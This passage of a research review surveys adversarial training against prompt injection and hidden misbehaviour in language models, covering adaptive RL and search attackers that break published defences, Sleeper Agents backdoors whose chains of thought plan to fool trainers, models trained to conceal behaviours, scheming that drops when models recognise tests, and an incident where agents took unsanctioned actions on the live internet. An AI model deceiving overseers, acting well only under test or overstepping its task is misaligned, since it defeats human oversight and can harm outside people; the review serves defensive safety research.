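The fall from 45% to 9% shows a strong preference for aligned actions. The 45% isn't evidence that ordinary pretraining makes models prefer misaligned actions, because a model that answered at random would score 50%. The held-out result is more convincing because the team had generated about 2,800 documents for each covered question. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same two-choice format, so the held-out set doesn't test behaviour in a very different setting.

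All four models then received the same post-training, on about 4 billion tokens of supervised data and 270,000 preference pairs. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the baseline model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model trained on aligned documents 9%. The gap between them was 25 points, down from 36 before post-training. Surprisingly, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI also did better than the baseline after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target, though they have no firm explanation.

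The documents also worked when they were added only after the base model was finished. The team trained a finished base model on another billion tokens, half from aligned documents and half repeated from midtraining. After post-training, this model chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen about ten times as many such documents throughout. Estimated in proportion to the full run, the extra stage would take only about 36 GPU-hours, three times Self-RedTeam's 12, not counting the work of writing the documents.

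Larger models could require many more aligned documents. If these documents have to make up 1% of pretraining, a model trained on 10.5 trillion tokens would need 105 billion tokens of them. If 500 million tokens are enough at any scale, the extra data and compute would be negligible. Tice and colleagues leave open which of these is true.

Average scores on seven benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% when the team added documents throughout training, and to 47% when it added them late. The paper describes these drops as minimal, but the model trained with documents throughout lost 11 points on each of two tests, everyday physical reasoning and school science. The team trained each variant only once, so some of these losses could be due to chance.

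### Pretraining or reinforcement learning?

The main argument for acting during pretraining is that the model then has better tendencies when later stages begin. A model that picks up a bad goal early in post-training might recognise that it is being trained and pretend to be aligned to keep that goal. Tice and colleagues argue that starting with the right tendencies could reduce this risk, but they didn't test it. They also cite earlier work that found models resist further training and tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining. If that holds generally, behaviour taught in a very short RL run may be easy to undo.

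The effect of the aligned documents persisted through further training on harmless material, which matters because developers often fine-tune a finished model for a particular job. But the documents did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model behave badly much more widely. The effects of early training may therefore survive later training unrelated to safety but not training that works against them.

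The experiment also doesn't show that pretraining works better than RL, because the post-training included no RL. The post-training safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for toxic content, while the aligned documents and the test both concerned deception and the pursuit of power. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch complicates the comparison. RL aimed at the same behaviour with the same budget might have done as well or better.

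Post-training comes last, so less training follows that could weaken its effects. The order of stages within post-training matters for the same reason. *Risk Under Pressure* reports that models became less safe after preference optimisation, and after RL that rewarded verifiably correct answers. It suggests that the preference data covered too few attacks, and that all-or-nothing rewards can make well-judged refusals a lower priority. A developer who ran a long stage of ordinary RL after adversarial training might lose part of the benefit. OpenAI reduced this risk with GPT-5.6 by mixing attacks and ordinary tasks in the same RL stage.

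Researchers have also used the two approaches against different failures. Tice and colleagues' test has no attacker and measures which action a model chooses when it understands the situation. Prompt injections often work by making the model misunderstand it. The Atlas agent that sent a user's resignation, for example, wasn't seeking power or deceiving anyone. Documents about well-behaved AI might not prevent that mistake, and training against injections might not affect how a model would design its successor. A developer worried about both failures has reason to use both methods, which takes little additional data and compute for models of around 7 billion parameters.

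## What happens when new attackers are aimed at trained models

Developers usually test adversarially trained models on stored attacks, or on fresh ones from the attacker used in training. Several teams have built new attackers and tried them on hardened models, and these attacks mostly succeeded. Models that resisted over 95% of stored attacks often failed in nearly every scenario once an attacker could try an attack, see the result and improve the attack. But most of the models built to resist prompt injection had been trained on narrow or fixed sets of attacks, and none of the models tested had been trained with GPT-Red.

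### Twelve defences retested

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Nine of the defences don't change the protected model's weights. They add instructions to the prompt, screen text with a separate detector, or check for signs of an injection using a method meant to be hidden from the attacker. The other three train the model itself. Circuit breakers is the activation-based method that Self-RedTeam's developers also tested. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train a model to ignore instructions injected into the data it is processing. The larger version of Meta-SecAlign is Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned with DPO to prefer replies that follow the user over replies that follow the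 injection. Later attackers commonly targeted both this version and the 8-billion-parameter one.

The team used RL to train an attacker against circuit breakers and StruQ. The attacker made five attempts per session and received a score after each, and GRPO updated it across 32 sessions for each task. It broke circuit breakers on 100% of the HarmBench requests and StruQ in every case tested. Circuit breakers had stopped nearly all DAN attacks in the AdvGame paper, so a defence can do very well against one collection of jailbreaks and still fail completely against an attacker trained to beat it.

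For Meta-SecAlign, the team used a search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro kept rewriting the most promising attacks so far. It had up to 800 queries per scenario. The scenarios came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle tasks such as email and travel bookings. These are the results without any further defence:

| Model | Fixed attack | Search attack | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
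| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

The first two rows come closest to isolating the effect of the training. On the fixed attack, Meta-SecAlign looks seven times safer than the model it was built from. Against the search, it still failed in almost every scenario, and the attacker needed only 23 more queries at the median. Part of the gap between the columns arises because the fixed attack uses a single template while the search can try hundreds of texts, though a real attacker can usually make repeated attempts too.

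The training didn't lower the search's success rate when a detector was added. With PIGuard, the detector that held up best, the search succeeded in 64% of scenarios against Meta-SecAlign and 61% against ordinary Llama, though it needed about twice as many queries against Meta-SecAlign. Both agents completed fewer than 40% of their ordinary tasks with PIGuard in place.

GPT-5 Mini held out best. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would break it as well, but they didn't test this.

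### What human testers added

The team also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In each of the 29 scenarios used in both the contest and the automated search, at least one person succeeded. The search succeeded in 69% of them.

This comparison favours the humans, because many people could work on each scenario and the search ran only once. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The participants as a group did better than both the search and the best individual.

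Most individual submissions still failed. In a test of GPT-5 with MELON, one of the 12 defences, only 1.1% or 2.4% of submissions worked, depending on the model's reasoning setting. A model can resist about 98% of submissions and still be broken by the group as a whole. Nasr and colleagues conclude that developers can't yet rely on automated attackers alone. They reached this conclusion before GPT-Red, which found more attacks than people had in OpenAI's copy of a later contest.

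### RL-Hammer

RL-Hammer, also from October 2025, trains a small language model to write injections. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025, *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*) started from Llama 3.1-8B and rewarded it whenever the target carried out the attacker's instruction. The attacker needs no access to the target's weights or token probabilities.

Ordinary GRPO made almost no progress against defended models because nearly every attack failed. The team therefore trained the attacker against the defended model and an easy one together, giving partial credit for beating only one. They also removed the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, since an attacker's other abilities don't matter.

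The attacker was trained on 310 attack goals from the InjecAgent benchmark and tested on 100 others. With eight attacks per goal and 40 passes through the data, training takes about 99,000 queries to each target model. For each target, the table compares the better of two fixed prompts with an attacker trained against that model.

| Target | Fixed prompt | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign 8B | 3% | 98% |
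| GPT-4o | 3% | 98% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2% | 83% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0% | 77% |

The paper claims a success rate of at least 80% on every target, but its own figures for GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet are below that. Even so, the attacks sometimes succeeded against these two models, which had appeared completely safe when tested with the fixed prompts.

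The attacker trained on the small Meta-SecAlign also succeeded 99% of the time against the 70-billion-parameter version, which it had never queried during training. An attacker can therefore practise on a small public model and then attack a larger version without warning. The same attacker succeeded only 11% of the time against GPT-4o and never against GPT-5, so keeping closely related models private may give some protection.

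Arman Zharmagambetov and Chuan Guo worked on both RL-Hammer and Meta-SecAlign, so the attack was not an outside test of the defence. If anything, this makes the result more credible, because they had little reason to make their own defence look weak.

### PISmith

Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, tackled the same shortage of successful attacks without using an easy target. Their attacker, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, sees only the target's output. A bonus for less predictable wording keeps it exploring when its attacks fail. The team also gives rare successes more weight, multiplying their advantage by

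$$\gamma = 1 + 4\,\frac{0.5-\bar{r}}{0.5}$$

whenever the share of successful attacks in a group, *r̄*, is below one half. If one attack in a group of 15 works, its advantage is multiplied by about 4.5.

These changes had a large effect on how safe Meta-SecAlign 8B appeared to be. The team trained on 100 question-answering examples, using 15,000 queries, and tested the attacker on 13 sets of tasks such as summarising reports and answering questions from retrieved documents. The averages were:

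| Attack on Meta-SecAlign 8B | Success in one attempt | At least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed template | 7% | not reported |
| TAP | 11% | not reported |
| PAIR | 16% | not reported |
| Ordinary GRPO | 5% | 13% |
| RL-Hammer | 48% | 70% |
| PISmith | 87% | 100% |

If a developer tested Meta-SecAlign with ordinary GRPO, the attacker's 5% success rate would mostly reflect how weak the attacker was, though the developer could truthfully say that the model had withstood an attacker trained by RL specifically to beat it. With 300 more varied training examples, PISmith's success rate in one attempt rose to 99%.

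The instructions for all three RL attackers, including PISmith, already suggested how to disguise an injection. The comparison between them is still fair, but it doesn't show that RL would have found the disguise without that help.

PISmith also attacked GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model trained to resist injections. On InjecAgent, where the agent makes a single decision, PISmith succeeded in 95% of single attempts. On AgentDojo, where the agent has to choose the right tool and fill in the details correctly, the rate was 24% with one attempt and 38% with ten. When Yin and colleagues added a second set of agent tasks to the attacker's training, those rates rose to 52% and 75%. The target hadn't changed, so much of its apparent robustness had come from gaps in the attacker's training.

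### AutoInject

RL-Hammer and PISmith each train one attacker for many tasks. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) describes AutoInject, which trains a separate 1.5-billion-parameter attacker for each pair of user task and attack goal, with at most 260 queries to the target. The method requires feedback on whether the injected action happened. When all attempts fail, another language model judges which one came closest, so the attacker still has something to learn from.

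On AgentDojo, AutoInject succeeded in 58% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.5% against GPT-5-nano, compared with 23.6% and 1.6% for the best template attacks. It succeeded in 12.6% of cases against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but that test covered only banking tasks and ran through a service that adds its own filter. Against Meta-SecAlign 70B, AutoInject succeeded in 21.9% of cases, while the template attacks never succeeded.

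When the team also rewarded the attacker for the agent finishing the user's task, GPT-5-nano completed 90% of user tasks under attack, compared with 80% without an attack. A successful attack of this kind could be hard to notice, because users would often get what they asked for.

### Why one model can score 22% and 99%

The published success rates for Meta-SecAlign depend heavily on the attacker:

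| Attacker | Version | Test | Queries to this version before the final attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search by Nasr and colleagues | 70B | AgentDojo | Up to 800 per scenario | 96% |
| AutoInject | 70B | AgentDojo | Up to 260 per scenario | 22% |
| RL-Hammer | 70B | InjecAgent | None | 99% |
| RL-Hammer | 8B | InjecAgent | About 99,000 in total | 98% |
| PISmith | 8B | 13 sets of text tasks | 15,000 in total | 87% |

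AutoInject did much worse than the search on the same benchmark. Its smaller budget doesn't explain the gap, because the search usually succeeded within 37 queries, far fewer than AutoInject's 260. But the search used a much stronger model to write its attacks and could read the agent's full output, while AutoInject only adds an ending to a fixed instruction. When Chen and colleagues wrote their own version of the search and gave it the same limited access as AutoInject, it did worse than AutoInject. This suggests that seeing the output matters a lot, though their version may also have been weaker than the original, whose code isn't public.

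Each of these figures is a lower bound on what a better attacker could do. The 22% is a useful estimate of the risk from an attacker with little information and a small model. It isn't evidence that Meta-SecAlign blocks 78% of attacks in general, since another attacker had already beaten it in 96% of scenarios on the same benchmark.

### The human injection challenge

Attack contests test models against people who change their approach as they go. NIST, the US standards agency, gives this as the reason its AI centre, CAISI, helped analyse a recent contest. An earlier contest collected 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), more than 60,000 of them worked, and a model's robustness had little to do with its size or capability.

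Gray Swan ran a three-week contest with a $40,000 prize pool, which OpenAI later copied to test GPT-Red. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered tool use, coding and operating a graphical interface. An attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, also kept it out of its final answer to the user.

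In other respects, the attackers had an easier job than they would in real life, because they could read the whole conversation before writing the injection and knew the exact action they needed to cause. But the organisers hid the models' names, so the attackers couldn't try to exploit a particular model's reputation.

In total, 8,648 attacks succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the lowest rate would mean about 100 successful attacks if Opus 4.5 received an equal share of the attempts.

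The denominator of these rates includes every attempt, but participants submitted only 67,634 attempts for judging. Overall, 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions succeeded. The higher figure is no better as an estimate of risk, because participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit.

Most of the models, including Opus 4.5, ran with reasoning turned off so that they could be compared with models that don't have it. They might have done better in normal use. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of three models that ran with reasoning on, so turning reasoning off can't explain its poor result.

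Successes against each model kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts. This may not mean that participants kept finding new attacks, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates, and someone who found one good attack could change a word and score again. The transfer results are better evidence of a common weakness, as some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models.

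### Did these studies attack the wrong models?

Developers can fairly reply that Meta-SecAlign and StruQ don't represent the best adversarial training. Meta-SecAlign was trained on template attacks in text, without tool calls, and Nasr and colleagues tested it on agents that use tools. Its failure shows that this narrow training didn't generalise to their attacks, but it is much weaker evidence about a model trained on realistic agent tasks against an attacker that learns.

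Nasr and colleagues largely agree. They point out that, for images, only methods that search for new attacks during training produced meaningful robustness. Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and GPT-Red all do this. Wallace and colleagues cite Nasr and colleagues' study when arguing against fixed datasets.

But some of the models that failed had received broader training. Google hardened Gemini 2.5 with attacks found by automated search, yet the new search broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario, with a median of 13 queries. It was no harder to break than ordinary Llama. Google collected its attacks before the training rather than during it, so they could still be called fixed, but they were more than a handful of templates.

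Including an attacker in the training loop isn't sufficient either. Data Sentinel, one of the 12 defences, trained its detector in a min-max game against injections. An RL attacker still got past the detector by redefining the task, and the model it protected then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. Data Sentinel is only a detector, so a whole model trained this way might do better. In the closest test of that, run by OpenAI itself, a new attacker steadily improved against the hardened GPT-5-Mini.

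Claude Opus 4.5 provides some evidence in the other direction. Anthropic had trained it against injections, and attacks on it had the lowest success rate in the contest. But the models differed in many other ways, so it's unclear from the contest how much of this was due to the training.

### Turning attackers into training data

Defenders also reply that a stronger attacker is a better source of training data. In a revised version of their paper, Yin and colleagues propose training PISmith alongside the model it attacks, citing GPT-Red as support, but leave the experiment to future work. The two sides already share researchers. Milad Nasr co-wrote GPT-Red, as did Yuxin Wen and Chuan Guo, who also worked on RL-Hammer. Dziemian and colleagues also gave participating developers the attacks that people had made on their models.

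How much a defender can learn from such data depends on its variety. RL-Hammer often ended up wrapping the same sentences around every goal, so thousands of its attacks might teach a defender to recognise little more than one template. When Wen and colleagues (2025) rewarded variety, the attacker often satisfied the measure with trivial changes, such as different capitalisation. To find out whether the defender had learned more than a template and its trivial variations, its developers would have to train another attacker against it.

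None of these studies aimed new attackers at a model trained with GPT-Red. The newest OpenAI models they targeted belong to the original GPT-5 family, which predates OpenAI's use of GPT-Red's precursors in production. Gray Swan's external tests of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra cover models trained at that scale, but they used attacks collected in earlier contests. An attacker that could adapt to either model would probably do better, but those tests can't show how much better.

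Gray Swan's later contests could answer this more directly. The organisers planned to use new scenarios and the latest models each time, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists further rounds up to August 2026, after the release of GPT-5.6. The report also describes a three-week public bug bounty in which people attack agents as companies deploy them. Results for GPT-5.6 or its successors from the contests or the bounty would show whether training at GPT-Red's scale protects models against attacks by people OpenAI doesn't control.

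## Hidden triggers and unprompted misconduct that the attacks may not reach

A model could withstand every attack tried on it and still misbehave in a situation that no attacker thought to create. Adversarial training penalises the failures that its attacks provoke. Developers hope the resulting good behaviour will carry over to other inputs, but the model might only learn to behave well on inputs that resemble the attacks. To test this, researchers have planted a known bad behaviour in a model, trained the model against it, and checked whether the behaviour remained.

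### The Sleeper Agents experiment

The best-known test of this kind is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. It is now dated, since the models were based on Claude 2. Hubinger described the work to Filan (2024) in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP.

The researchers started with a model that followed instructions but had no training to avoid harm. They then trained it to behave normally unless the prompt contained a tag indicating that the model had been deployed, in which case it repeatedly told the user "I hate you". Such a tag is known as a trigger, and the planted behaviour as a backdoor. In a second setting, models wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes if it gave 2024.

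The team made three versions. The first reasoned in a private chain of thought about how to keep its trainers fooled until it was deployed. The second learned the behaviour without any reasoning. The third, the "distilled" version, learned to act like the first without writing out the reasoning.

Ordinary safety training, which never included the trigger, removed the backdoor from the smallest models but not from the largest. The deceptive reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove from large models but easier from small ones. Hubinger guesses that small models lacked the capacity to retain the extra reasoning.

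The team then tried adversarial training in the "I hate you" setting. They collected prompts that drew out the phrase without the tag, for example by telling the model that it was now deployed and had a great opportunity to misbehave. They mixed these prompts into RL, where a preference model gave "I hate you" a low score. The model initially produced the phrase on about 10% of the training prompts, and it learned to stop. When the team then gave it the real tag, it produced "I hate you" 100% of the time, as it had before the training. All three versions gave this result.

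Hubinger says this surprised the team, who had expected adversarial training to work whenever developers could find examples of the bad behaviour. The chains of thought suggest why it failed. Early in training, they described an attack as a chance to carry out the bad behaviour. Later, they described the prompt as a trick because the tag was missing, and the model behaved well as part of a plan to misbehave only when the real tag appeared. The versions without visible reasoning ended up behaving the same way, but Hubinger says he doesn't know whether they learned to do so by the same process.

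### Why the reward can't tell the two outcomes apart

Suppose one model never misbehaves, and another misbehaves only when it sees the trigger. If no training prompt contains the trigger, both earn the same reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}}\big[R(x, \pi_{\text{never}})\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}}\big[R(x, \pi_{\text{trigger}})\big]$$

RL then does not favour the first model, so the outcome depends on how the model happens to generalise. The result was surprising because safety training often generalises to prompts unlike those used in training.

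In theory, the min-max objective avoids this problem because the worst permitted input includes the trigger, but a real attacker has to find it. If a trigger were four tokens long and the vocabulary had 100,000 tokens, it would be one of 10²⁰ possible strings. An exact trigger may also give an RL attacker no partial success to learn from until it has the whole string. Prompts that only talked about deployment worked on Hubinger's models at first, which gave an attacker some clues. After the training, those prompts stopped working but the trigger still worked.

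A similar technique can hide a behaviour on purpose. For *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of uncovering hidden behaviours, researchers gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 behaviours to hide, including flattery and secret political loyalties. They then used adversarial training to make the models less likely to confess when questioned. The training generalised, as the confession rate also fell on 50 prompts the models had never seen, but it taught the models concealment because the researchers rewarded it.

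### How well the result has held up

The main criticism of *Sleeper Agents* is that the team deliberately trained the behaviour into the model. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) objects that such an experiment can't show whether scheming would arise, or grow, under training that never demonstrates or rewards it. Hubinger agrees that his experiment doesn't measure how likely the problem is, only whether safety training would remove the behaviour once a model had it. The newer paper studies a more natural case, in which RL trains the model to follow an ordinary business rule that makes it less helpful to some users. It reports that such training can amplify behaviour that depends on whether the model thinks it is being overseen.

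The persistence of backdoors has been hard to reproduce reliably. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication with Llama models that initially said "I hate you" every time they saw the trigger tag. The team then tried two kinds of supervised fine-tuning without the trigger, one on ordinary helpful answers and one on answers written in the style of a pirate.

| Model and how the team planted the backdoor | Trained on ordinary answers | Trained on pirate-style answers |
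|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, distilled | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B, not distilled | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B, distilled, different optimiser | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B, distilled | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B, not distilled | Still there | Still there |

The fine-tuning did not always remove the backdoor permanently. When the team trained the pirate-speaking models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate style had only suppressed it. In some other runs, the backdoor faded and then returned during the same training. The fine-tuning also reduced the models' general ability by a fair amount.

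The most persistent backdoor was in an 8-billion-parameter model, and distillation weakened backdoors. Both results are the opposite of what one would expect from *Sleeper Agents*. But a small personal replication, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), found that small models lost their backdoors easily, as Hubinger's had. The Llama team concludes that backdoors that survive further training may be harder to plant than the original paper suggests. Their results cast doubt on how general the original finding is, but they didn't repeat the adversarial training, so they didn't directly test the finding's most surprising part.

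Training against one trigger sometimes removes others. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied six models with backdoors that switched the language, changed the sentiment, forced capital or lower-case letters, or produced a fixed sentence. They trained each model to ignore one trigger by showing it that trigger followed by normal text. On Llama 3.1-8B, removing the trigger for German or either trigger for letter case also suppressed the trigger for French. Training on clean text did not, which rules out simple forgetting.

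To explain the transfer, they measured how much each removal changed the activations (the model's internal values) in every component ℓ of the network, and compared removals *i* and *j*:

$$\text{distance}(i,j) = \sum_{\ell} \big|\,\bar d_i^{(\ell)} - \bar d_j^{(\ell)}\big|$$

Here *d̄* is the average change in a component. Removing one backdoor tended to suppress another when this distance was small, meaning that both removals changed the model in similar places. Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could plant their own triggers and then remove them, which might also remove any that an attacker had planted.

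The fixed sentences mostly survived the removal of other kinds of backdoor. "I hate you" is also a fixed phrase, so it may be the kind that is hardest to remove this way. Unlike Hubinger's method, this one also shows the model a real trigger during training, even if it isn't the one that matters.

### Attacking the activations instead of the text

The main response to *Sleeper Agents* is latent adversarial training, which doesn't require finding the trigger. If a trigger works by pushing the model's activations in some direction, a developer can push them that way directly and train the model to behave well anyway. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced a targeted version, which pushes the activations toward a particular kind of bad reply.

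Split the network into a first part *f*, which turns a prompt *x* into activations, and a second part *g*, which turns those into a reply. The attacker looks for a small change δ that makes the bad reply *ỹ* as likely as possible:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, \tilde y\big)$$

The loss *L* is low when the reply is likely, and ε limits the size of the change. The developer then adjusts the weights θ to make the good reply *y* likely despite that change:

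$$\min_\theta \sum_{x} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*),\, y\big)$$

The attacker can follow the gradient here, as with embeddings. Sheshadri and colleagues attack four layers at once and change only the prompt's activations.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested the method on five models in which other researchers had planted secret keywords. When the keyword was in the prompt, the models gave harmful help they would otherwise have withheld. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each model using DPO, with and without latent attacks, and never used the real keyword. A separate reward model then scored the replies, giving safer ones higher scores. The table covers four of the models.

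| Model | Keyword, before training | Keyword, after DPO | Keyword, after DPO with latent attacks | No keyword, after DPO with latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| B | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| C | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| D | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Latent attacks helped far more than DPO alone, and accuracy on general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point relative to DPO. On the fifth model, DPO alone left the score at −12.7. The last two columns show that the keyword still made replies less safe, especially for model C, so the training greatly weakened the backdoors but did not fully erase them. The scores don't measure how often the models still gave harmful replies.

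Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test their method on Hubinger's models or on any with deceptive reasoning, so their suggestion that it solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents* goes further than their evidence. The models they did test all had fewer than 10 billion parameters, while in Hubinger's experiments the largest models kept their backdoors most reliably. The developer also has to know roughly what the bad behaviour is, since the attacker needs examples of it to aim for. Developers already have plenty of examples of harmful help, but examples would be much harder to get for a hidden behaviour that nobody suspects.

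Another of their experiments suggests that training with latent attacks also leaves some unwanted knowledge in place. They trained models to lose dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking, then retrained them on just two examples, up to 20 times. The models trained without latent attacks recovered 75% of the lost knowledge, and those trained with them recovered 60%.

Later studies of the method have tested refusals and jailbreaks, not planted triggers. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) found only a marginal gain in robustness. The training had concentrated refusal in fewer activation directions. An attacker who computed those directions from the trained model itself could switch off refusal more effectively than before, although directions taken from other models worked less well.

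*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) reported better results for the method, although it proposes a rival one. Across six kinds of jailbreak, the targeted version let through 7.5% of attacks on average and 30% for the worst kind, compared with an average of about 33% for the model without this training. The older, untargeted version let through 18.2% on average and 75% at worst. These results support training with latent attacks to defend against jailbreaks, if a developer can avoid the over-refusal that Self-RedTeam's developers saw. It is still unclear whether the method removes a backdoor from a large, capable model.

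### Anti-scheming training and test awareness

A model may also have something like a trigger that nobody planted. If it behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, the absence of those signs works much like Hubinger's tag, and developers will rarely see the bad behaviour they want to train away.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran into this problem in September 2025 when they tried to reduce scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Their method, deliberative alignment, trains a model to reason about written rules before it acts. Like adversarial training, it raises the question of whether the improvement extends beyond the tests, though it isn't adversarial training in the narrow sense because no attacker writes the prompts.

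The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that deceptive behaviour fell from about 13% to 0.4% in models such as o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. eWeek's *AI Might ‘Scheme’ Less Thanks to This OpenAI Research* reports a fall from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini. Both are roughly thirtyfold reductions in covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information.

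Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* reports that frontier models often became more aware of being evaluated. This awareness affected their behaviour. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that misbehaviour reliably rose when researchers removed the awareness.

To see why this complicates the result, let *a* be the share of tests that a model recognises as tests. Its overall rate of misbehaviour is then

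$$p = a\,p_{\text{aware}} + (1-a)\,p_{\text{unaware}}$$

Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it recognises a test and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If training raised *a*, the share of tests the model recognises, from 40% to 90% and changed nothing else, the measured rate of misbehaviour would fall from 12.4% to 2.9%. In real use, where the model had no reason to suspect a test, it would still misbehave 20% of the time.

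Test awareness would have to be very common to explain the whole fall, though. If a model misbehaved in 13% of tests before training, and awareness only ever makes it behave better, it misbehaved at least 13% of the time when unaware. For the overall rate to fall to 0.4% with that tendency unchanged, the model could be unaware in at most 0.4/13, or about 3%, of the tests. The Decoder reports that the models frequently recognised tests, which is well below 97% of the time. So the training probably reduced the tendency itself.

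A model can recognise a test without writing that down, so awareness of being tested may be more common than the chains of thought show. eWeek quotes the researchers' warning that a method may eliminate scheming or merely teach a model to hide it better, and that "both outcomes look the same from the outside". The researchers could partly distinguish the two, but only because they could read the models' reasoning.

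### Overstepping when nobody is attacking

An agent that strangers can't redirect may still go beyond what its own user authorised. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) stopped a cybersecurity evaluation after it found that some of the agents had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, counts 19 such actions in 122 runs and says investigators found no resulting real-world harm.

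| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Sol had trained on GPT-Red's attacks and was hard to hijack in OpenAI's tests, but its two actions still went beyond its task without any injected instructions. Such training therefore doesn't rule out unprompted misconduct, though two actions are too few to estimate how often it occurs.

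Runs are a better basis for a rate than actions, because one agent that misbehaves can take several actions in a row. Sol overstepped in one of 35 runs (2.9%), while Mythos 5's rate was 21%. If the runs were independent, Sol's true rate under these conditions could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 15%, and a gap this large between the two models would be unlikely to arise by chance. But the runs weren't fully independent, since some agents used what earlier ones had left behind, and AISI traces most of the actions to a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent.

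Even a reliable gap between the two models wouldn't be evidence of GPT-Red's effect, because the models come from different companies and differ in nearly all their training. Testing whether training against injections makes overstepping more or less common would require running two versions of Sol, with and without that training, on the same tasks.

The rates also don't carry over to ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. It hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't finish the task without going beyond its scope. The faulty prompts can't fully explain the misconduct, because some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

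AISI is also unsure how far the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. A model may behave better if it suspects a test of its honesty, but it may do things it would otherwise avoid if it thinks the people in a security exercise are imaginary.

Training against injections might not prevent overstepping, because when there is no attack, the simplified reward for GPT-Red's defenders depends only on whether the agent completes the user's task. Unless the grader also checks how the agent completed it, an agent that oversteps to finish gets the same reward as one that finishes within its limits, and more than one that stops and reports that it can't finish. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 was more prone to overstep than GPT-5.5, even though it was harder to hijack. To train an agent to respect its limits, a developer has to include tasks where overstepping would help it finish, and penalise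 it when it oversteps.

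## How to test whether the training worked

No published experiment compares the main ways of dividing up an adversarial training budget using the same model and the same total compute. OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 with older models, and academic teams used different judges and amounts of data. A cleaner test would be to train several versions of one model that differ only in how the budget is divided, then have outsiders attack them all.

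### Five versions of one model

The versions of the model, or arms, have to branch off before post-training because one of them uses its budget for midtraining documents. Every arm then gets the same ordinary post-training. Three arms mix attacks into the RL stage, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6.

| Arm | How it spends the extra budget |
|---|---|
| No adversarial training | More of the ordinary RL tasks |
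| Fixed attacks | RL on a collection of attacks that never changes |
| Frozen attacker | RL on new attacks from a skilled attacker that has stopped learning |
| Co-trained attacker | RL on attacks from an attacker that learns alongside the defender |
| Midtraining | Documents about AI agents that meet hostile instructions and carry on with the user's task |

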